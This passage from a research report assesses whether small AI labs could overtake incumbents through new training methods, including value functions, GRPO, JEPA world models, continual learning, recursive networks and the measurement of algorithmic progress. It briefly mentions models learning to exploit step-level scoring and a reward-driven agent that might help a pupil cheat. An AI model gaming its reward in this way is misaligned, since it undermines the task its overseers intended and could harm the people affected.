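DeepSeek did without a value function when it trained its first widely used reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version, trained by RL on final scores alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives every step of attempt i the same signal:

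A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores)/(standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r_i is the attempt's final score. The paper gives two main reasons for avoiding a value function. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of extra memory and compute. It is also hard to learn, because a reasoning model often revises its work, so a half-finished answer is a poor guide to the final one.

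*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also describes two related ideas that DeepSeek tried and gave up. One was to reward individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. The other was to search through possible continuations, as chess programs do, but text has far more possible continuations than chess, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value function accurate enough to guide the search.

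When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection, Sutskever said it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He accepted that value functions might be difficult to learn but fully expected developers to use them.

#### Experiments since DeepSeek-R1

Some of the difficulty came from a badly chosen setting. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RL method with a value function, has a setting called λ that controls how much of the final score reaches earlier steps directly. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was at its usual 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) explains that in long attempts, the usual λ lets very little of the final score reach the early steps. A step 100 tokens before the end receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the score. Earlier steps learn almost entirely from the value function's estimates, which may be badly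 wrong.

ByteDance's researchers trained the value function on the full score of each attempt, and adjusted λ to the attempt's length when they updated the model itself. Before starting RL, they also trained the value function on attempts by a fixed model, a technique from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5 with plain PPO and 60.4 with the new method, more than ten points above the best earlier methods without a value function.

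Another obstacle is that ordinary value functions don't improve much with size. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value functions with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to judge a single model's half-finished solutions. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot with the random starting values. The researchers think this is because an ordinary value function makes its estimate in a single pass, with a fixed number of sequential calculations, while judging a partial proof may require working through it.

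They therefore built a value function that writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its errors fell more as it grew, and a model trained with it did better on six mathematics benchmarks. The value function needs information about the model it is judging, because a strong model may be able to finish a partial proof that a weak one can't. Even GPT-5 gave poor estimates without enough of this information.

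Methods without a value function have also improved. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on three years of AIME problems, compared with 47.4% for the next-best method it tested. Value functions may well make RL more efficient, but the published gains are mostly in mathematics, and some of the best came from ByteDance, which has large models of its own. If value functions only speed up RL, as Sutskever thinks, they are unlikely to give a small lab a lasting lead.

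### Learning from experience without human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "era of experience". They want agents to learn mainly by acting over long periods and observing the results, with rewards from the world rather than from people's opinions of their answers. This would avoid pre-training's reliance on existing human text, which Sutton objects to.

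Silver has since founded a lab, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a strict version of this idea. The lab plans to use no pre-training and no human data, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia.

The historical precedent is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of a game. For each position, its network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win. The program explored several hundred continuations, guided by the network, and usually found a better move than the network had first suggested. It played against itself in this way and trained the network to predict the moves it had found and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading conventional program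 after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's AI chips.

AlphaZero needed no human games, but it was not sample-efficient. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero needed about 240 times as many. This was practical because a computer can play a game of chess with very little computation.

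Removing human data also helped less than it may appear. Huang and Lin credit it with raising the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But the stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network. A closer comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. That 327-point lead means winning about 87% of games, which is still a large advantage.

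#### Rewards outside games

Unlike a game, most work has no clear winner, so Silver and Sutton suggest basing rewards on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a second network would combine relevant measurements into a reward and adjust that reward when the user was dissatisfied.

Such rewards may take months to arrive, and an agent can't speed up a school year as it can a game of chess. They can also encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for a pupil's exam results might help the pupil cheat. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it used neural networks to score answers, so it relied on fixed rules for mathematics and coding instead.

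The best results outside games are in subjects where a program can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model wrote its own coding problems and a computer checked them. The average gain rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points at 14 billion.

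Both systems began with networks pre-trained on human text or code, so they don't show that an agent can do without such data. The evidence that agents can learn language from scratch is much weaker. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, simulated agents that had to cooperate invented a simple code for objects and actions. Such a code is very far from a scientific argument, and a lab that doesn't use human data must also pay for the experience that text would have replaced.

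### World models that predict abstract representations

A world model predicts what will happen next, given what an agent sees and does. LeCun thinks it should not have to predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on such details.

His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The input is a video with parts hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, called representations, and a predictor estimates the representations of the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference

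|P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

where x is the visible video, y is the full video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without some precaution of this kind, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every video the same representation. If training works, the representations keep what is predictable, such as the position of a cup, and leave out most of what is not.

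Meta published V-JEPA 2, the best-known example, in June 2025 while LeCun was still there. Its encoder has about 1 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements, to learn how each movement would change the scene.

To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system tests many sequences of movements in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement and plans again. In two labs that had supplied none of the training data, the robot picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating people, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared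 with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

These results show that a system can learn to control a robot from very little robot data, which is a gain because such data is expensive. But the first stage used over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. The researchers also had to supply pictures of intermediate goals for the longer tasks, and the robot was sensitive to the position of its camera. In 2026, a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by about 20 percentage points.

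JEPA has also been useful alongside language. VL-JEPA, a model from December 2025, predicts the representation of a text instead of its exact words. It did better than a conventional model trained with the same data and image encoder, despite having half as many trainable parameters. However, no JEPA model has matched leading language models in mathematics, coding or general conversation. For now, the evidence better fits Hassabis's view that a world model could be part of a language-based system than LeCun's view that language models are the wrong route.

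### Learning after release

Most models lose what they learn when a conversation ends. Continual learning would store it in their parameters.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that adds information about a new product may make the model less accurate about history. Mixing old text into the new training data reduces this loss, but repeating the process for every customer or every day would be expensive.

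In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reported a way to limit these changes. They gave a model a memory with about a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model learns a new fact, the method updates only the slots that this fact uses much more than ordinary text does. The researchers taught the model trivia facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before the training. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, and by 11% with the memory method. It learned the new facts about equally well in all three cases. But remembering a fact is much easier than acquiring a professional skill, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for months of varied experience.

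#### Test-time training

Another approach, test-time training, updates some of a model's parameters while it works on a problem. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied it to long documents. Their model read a document in sections and trained itself to predict the next token as it read, which stored a compressed version of the text in its parameters. The original training had prepared the parameters to learn well from these updates.

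With 3 billion parameters, the model benefited as much from longer documents as a standard transformer did and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, because compression loses details. It also started afresh with each document, which avoids forgetting but prevents it from accumulating experience.

#### Learning from its own conclusions

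A model that learned for years would have to learn partly from its own conclusions. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models can do this. In the discussion published with *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he imagines a model that thinks for a while, writes down its conclusion and trains on it. Some conclusions would be wrong, and training would make the model more confident in them. Those errors would lead it to further mistakes, so he expects it to get worse in the long run.

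A reply in the same discussion shows that the effect of training a model on its own output depends on the exact procedure. Training on a very large random sample of that output should not change the model at all, because it already predicts its own output as well as possible. Training only on its most likely outputs makes it even more likely to produce them. Neither procedure adds information about the world.

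Another participant pointed out that agents could run experiments, gather new data and have people review the results before training on them. RL with a reliable grader already works this way. Byrnes's argument therefore seems strongest for subjects where nobody can check the conclusions.

### Small recursive networks

A recursive network applies the same few layers many times, so a small network can do a long calculation. Researchers hope such a network will learn to reason from a few examples without pre-training on text.

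The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has 7 million parameters and two layers. It starts with a question, a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it repeats this cycle three times, for a total of 42 layers of calculation (3 × 7 × 2). It can run the whole process up to 16 times, improving its answer each time, for a total of up to 672 layers.

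ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. TRM's paper reports 45% on the first and 8% on the second. ARC Prize measured 40% and 6.2% on private puzzles. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. At the time, some much larger language models scored lower. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

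#### What produces the scores

ARC Prize had already examined a similar system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Its designers at Sapient Intelligence attributed its success to two connected networks that work at different speeds, an arrangement they modelled on the brain. ARC Prize replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and got nearly the same score. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, and even one round of refinement raised the score by 13 percentage points.

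HRM and TRM also trained on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, along with many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies. This is within the rules, because the answers to the test grids stay hidden. But when ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with all the training puzzles. So most of its ability came from practice on the test puzzles rather than from general skills learned on others.

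TRM has the same limitation. It receives a label for each puzzle, and Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found in December 2025 that its accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the label with a blank or random one. They also found that about 11 points of its score came from a vote among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. An earlier method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which trained a new network on each puzzle alone, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

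These networks have therefore not learned to solve an unfamiliar puzzle on sight. AlphaZero's network was of a similar size and played Go better than any person, but nobody took that as evidence that a network that small could hold a conversation. Still, the results suggest that repeated refinement and a little training on each problem can replace a large model on some narrow tasks, which could be valuable to a company with a well-defined problem and little data.

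### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes thinks a small group could find a learning algorithm far more powerful than the one behind language models. He does not want this to happen soon, because he thinks such a system would be very dangerous and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells, and he regards it as a single general learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The instructions for building it must fit in a small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah. He infers that a fairly simple algorithm can learn to do all this and that researchers have not found it yet.

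Such an algorithm would learn a model of the world from an agent's own experience and some built-in rewards, and use that model to plan. It would target what Byrnes sees as the central weakness of language models, which is that they depend on imitating people, whereas the first mathematicians had no mathematics to imitate.

He argues that this discovery would favour small groups for two reasons:

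- *It would need little compute.* He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train the algorithm to human level, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
- *It would need little further work.* He expects most of the research to come before the algorithm can do anything that language models can't. After that, he thinks 30 person-years or less might take it well beyond human ability in almost every field, within about two years.

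If he is right, a lab with a couple of dozen people could do the whole job, and tens of thousands of other groups could do it too once they knew how.

#### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes's estimate of compute is the easiest part to check. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate, a graphics card running at 10¹⁴ would take 180 years to do as much computation as a brain does in its first 18 years. The brain also has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Byrnes can reply that intelligence may need less compute and memory than the brain has. But his estimate would then depend on his own view of what the cortex computes, which other researchers have no strong reason to share.

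Critics also doubt that the algorithm would arrive all at once. Its first versions would probably be inefficient, so a company with a large cluster could get useful results from them well before anyone could run them on a single graphics card. Developers could also combine an early version with language models. Either would give incumbents time to notice and respond. Byrnes answers that learning by imitation might hinder a brain-like system, and that researchers already know about the parts of the brain that would be easy to attach to a language model.

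A further objection is that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine perhaps 20 separate improvements. A lab that found five of them would have something useful but limited, and progress would be gradual. This objection is not conclusive, because one improvement might account for most of the benefit. A lab copying the finished algorithm piece by piece might also find that nothing works until it adds the last piece.

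Byrnes's argument shows that a better algorithm could exist, but we can't tell from the cortex or the genome how hard it is to find. Neuroscientists have tried to find it for decades, and Byrnes himself describes the existing simulations of the cortex as toy models with no practical use. HRM is another reason for caution, because the part its designers took from the brain contributed little.

He has also become more cautious in his claims about the limits of language models. In the February 2026 interview he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau" and said he would not have guessed that they would become so capable. He still thinks they struggle in areas that no book, website or specially commissioned dataset covers. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, but only for short tasks.

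### Whether the advantages last at larger scale

If any of these methods beats the standard one in a small experiment, it must still do so when both have much more data and compute and researchers have tuned both equally well.

Small experiments can mislead in either direction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. Together, the innovations improved compute efficiency less than tenfold, while an earlier estimate put the total gain over that period at 22,000-fold. MIT FutureTech's summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain in pre-training to innovations that help more as compute grows. A small lab could therefore reject a valuable method because it barely helps in a small test, or raise money on the strength of one that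 helps only at small scale.

| Proposal | Largest test described above | What happened as scale increased |
|---|---|---|
| Value functions | Model with 32 billion parameters | Ordinary value functions did not improve from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters; those that reason first did |
| Experience without human data | AlphaZero, 44 million games of chess | Strong gains in games; Absolute Zero's gains also grew with size, but its models were pre-trained on text |
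| Abstract world models | 1 billion parameters, a million hours of video | A larger encoder and more video helped modestly |
| Learning after release | 3 billion parameters, on long documents | Test-time training kept up with a standard transformer at this size |
| Small recursive networks | 27 million parameters | TRM did worse with four layers than with two |
| Brain-like algorithm | None | No working version to test |

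AlphaZero comes closest to passing, because it used a very large amount of compute to beat the best existing programs, but only in games with perfect rules and rewards. Researchers have compared value functions of several sizes, which is more informative than a single result. They have not published a comparison in which the model that the value function trains also grows to frontier size.

TRM's result with extra layers comes from a puzzle set with only about 1,000 training examples, where a larger network overfits. It may therefore be a poor guide to how recursion would perform with more data. Testing this would require training a recursive language model and a standard one on the same text at several sizes, which would cost far more than the few hundred dollars TRM needed.

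## Where past efficiency gains came from and what they cost to find

The methods behind today's models also began with small tests. Researchers have estimated how much compute these methods save and how much it took to find them. These estimates give some idea of whether a small lab could find the next one.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress usually means a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score last year and need 2.5 × 10²³ this year, their methods have become four times as efficient. Multiplying a run's actual compute by this factor gives its effective compute, the amount the older methods would have needed for the same result. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes savings from better training text. A method that saved data but used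 more compute would count as a step backwards.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, which most people round to three. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

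Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a very wide margin of error. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The MIRI figure includes post-training, the stages after pre-training such as RL, and covers 2023 to 2025, when reasoning models appeared. It is also based on the compute a developer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached. Such a developer can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, which the first developer to reach that score could not do. The researcher also drew the trend line through only the models that reached each score with the least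 compute.

Critics also pointed out that developers increasingly train models with the tests in mind. In the discussion published with *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic accepted 16- to 26-fold as a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, but thought it overstated algorithmic progress.

Ho's lower figure is also uncertain. His statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could badly distort the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. His own guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

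Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar estimates measure different things. Two of them are Ho's estimate and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The third concerns the cost of running models, which falls mostly because of distillation.

A tenfold saving in compute by a small lab would equal about two years of its competitors' progress if their efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if it improves tenfold, and less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold.

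### Better text

Ho's guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year implies about a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. He found this odd because the two networks have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains part of the gain, and that some methods save more compute in larger runs.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better data. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, chosen to suit the tasks they wanted models to do. Millidge sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, especially in RL, but he credits this partly to data, which made models good enough for RL to work.

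*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea with small models. It took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold.

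Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The six-year gain is much smaller than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two savings, and the yearly rate is only about half of Ho's. Patel and Han suspect that their runs were too small to capture some of the gains. Their ten tests were also fairly easy, and a coding test might have favored quite different text.

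They warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many design changes made large training runs possible by keeping them stable or reducing the memory they need, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. Careful filtering may also help small models most, since large models can learn from mediocre text as well. And filtering uses up a finite stock of web pages, so developers can't repeat a 12-fold gain indefinitely this way.

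### Many small improvements

The study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found less than a tenfold gain in small runs, used ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the savings were modest. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range saved the most, a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the calculation each unit in the network applies to its input) saved a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for changing the learning rate during training made less than a 5% difference.

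The savings also overlapped. When the team reversed four of the changes together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss expected from the individual results. An old component may fit badly into a new design, so testing components one at a time can overstate their value. This is another reason to doubt that the data savings described earlier would multiply to 30-fold.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

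The transformer itself was a much larger improvement. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens.

Gundlach's team trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They fitted the same formula to each:

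L − 1.9 = A/C^a

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated floor on the loss, like E in Hoffmann's formula. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and a is 0.093. For the LSTM, they are 39.7 and 0.067. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger.

With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the transformer's loss above the floor is 86.2/(10¹⁶)^0.093, or 2.80. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs (39.7/2.80)^(1/0.067) FLOP, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, or 15 times as much. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs.

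| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about six. Only the first row is close to the sizes the team trained, so the other rows are accurate only if the curves continue beyond those sizes.

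An invention of this kind helps the largest labs most. Suppose one lab can afford runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP and another can afford 10²², and both use LSTMs. If both switch to transformers, the first lab's runs become worth 91 times as much LSTM compute and the second lab's 3,200 times as much. The gap in effective compute grows from 10,000-fold to about 350,000-fold. Both labs have better models, but the smaller one is further behind, even if its own researchers made the discovery.

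#### The total gain up to 2023

Gundlach's team estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they took as typical of 2023. The switch to early transformers contributed 352-fold, a better balance between parameters and text contributed 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together contributed about 2.6-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

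The better balance came from Hoffmann's team, who found that developers should increase parameters and text in proportion as compute grows. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The saving from the newer scaling law also grows with scale, reaching about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula Gundlach's team derived. But it saves compute by using more text, so one of the two largest gains in the record made models less data-efficient.

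The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% puts the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years finding good settings for large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. The team's broader conclusion is better supported, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

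For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than chips improve in a decade. Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from using a few of them at increasing scale. A modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because developers keep increasing compute, but its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays the same.

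### The search for a "secret sauce"

Incumbents might also be ahead because of methods they keep to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate such methods from compute. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They fitted this equation:

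ln(y/(1 − y)) = b₀ + b·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for scores being capped at 100%. The period term is the progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better for their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

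The estimate of b is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Any other term of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/b). Shared progress added 0.69 between the first and last periods, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times as much compute.

By this measure, some companies do have company-specific efficiency advantages. Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but their margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

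#### Compute at the frontier

Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period, scoring 30%, and GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, scoring 85%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. The table breaks down the rise in score, measured in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI's and Meta's methods | +0.3 |
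| Remainder specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens's team concludes that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and about half of that reduction came from company-specific methods.

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The team used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the odd penalty of −1.3 would shrink to about −0.5. Returns to compute also look lower among large models. For the larger half of the main developers' models, b is only 0.47, which would reduce compute's contribution to about 1.7, still the largest part of the rise. The team also repeated the analysis without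 any models whose compute came from this outside source, and compute was still the largest contributor.

The extra savings that a method like the transformer brings in larger runs also count as a return on compute in the equation. The figures for small models include only the compute used to train those models and leave out any larger model that helped teach them. Some of the 60-fold advantage may therefore come from access to a good teacher model.

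The study suggests that ordinary improvements in methods can help a small lab produce very good small models but are unlikely to make up for a large shortage of compute at the frontier. It can't show what a fundamentally different way of learning would do, because nearly everyone used transformers during the period it covers. The team also left out reasoning models, the main new development of that period.

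### What discovery cost

New methods have often taken little compute to find. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, was built on two graphics chips (GPUs). He said no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. He concludes that research needs some compute, but that it is far from obvious it needs the largest amount ever.

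*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. The costs in the table assume the same chip as before, which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour.

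| Innovation | Year | Compute for published experiments (FLOP) | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $60 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $130 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $860 |
| Hoffmann's scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $150,000 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
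| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $530,000 |

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett classes seven of them as academic work. Some methods for spreading training over many machines needed very little computation but many chips at once. For one, the researchers used the equivalent of 1,536 Nvidia A100 chips.

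However, discovery is getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar improved only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million at the same price per FLOP.

These figures understate the total compute used for the research. Barnett counts only published experiments, so he leaves out failed ideas, preliminary work and most later tests at larger scale. He also had no access to unpublished methods at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and those methods may have taken more compute to develop.

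### Finding, validating and exploiting an idea

Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as tests with more and more compute showed that it worked. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 different ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would fail at scale. Sutskever replied that SSI has enough compute to convince itself and everyone else, and that showing that a different approach works does not require the largest possible scale.

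Their disagreement is easier to assess if we separate three stages of developing an idea. Finding an idea means thinking of a method and getting a first good result. Validating it means checking that the advantage lasts in larger runs, and exploiting it means using it to train a frontier model. Sutskever's examples are about finding, but exploiting an idea can take far more compute. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is a transformer, took nearly a million times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

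Barnett's list shows how seriously developers take validation. In 2022 OpenAI researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to show that models can learn to fill gaps in the middle of a text without getting worse at ordinary prediction. Two years later DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% more, to run its own tests of the method before adopting it. A small lab that wants to get an incumbent to adopt its method may therefore need only enough evidence to persuade the incumbent to test it.

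The results of small tests can be hard to interpret. In Patel and Han's experiments, the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at most of the budgets tested but scored worse at the largest, possibly because of noise. The Pile, a large and varied text collection, did much worse than the far smaller OpenWebText, though Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues say some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

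But a researcher can sometimes spot a growing advantage cheaply by testing at several scales. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 15-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 37-fold at 10¹⁷ and 91-fold at 10¹⁸. Training LSTMs to match the transformers at all three scales would cost about $130. Seeing the advantage grow would be a good reason to pay for a larger test, though it would not prove that the trend continues.

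A lab with 50 ideas could do the same. At the same chip price, it could test all of them with 10²² FLOP each for about $700,000, the best ten with 10²⁴ each for $14 million, and the best two with 10²⁵ each for $28 million. The real cost would be several times higher because most ideas need repeated attempts and careful tuning, but a lab with $1 billion could still afford it. The main risk is that the first round eliminates the best idea. A company with more chips can reduce that risk by starting with larger tests.

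Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this as one reason to expect labs with more compute to innovate faster. It points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Both companies also hired many of the best researchers, so this record doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The article also notes an advantage for smaller labs. A failed experiment in a very large training run is so expensive that the biggest companies may prefer proven methods, while a lab short of compute has to look for more efficient ones. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention and GRPO with much less compute than the leaders had.

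A small budget matters most when a lab exploits an idea. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at the same price, more than Flapping Airplanes raised in October. A lab whose method was 100 times as compute-efficient as existing ones could match that run for $14 million. A method that saved only data would not reduce the cost in this way.

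## Compute, people and automated research in small and large labs

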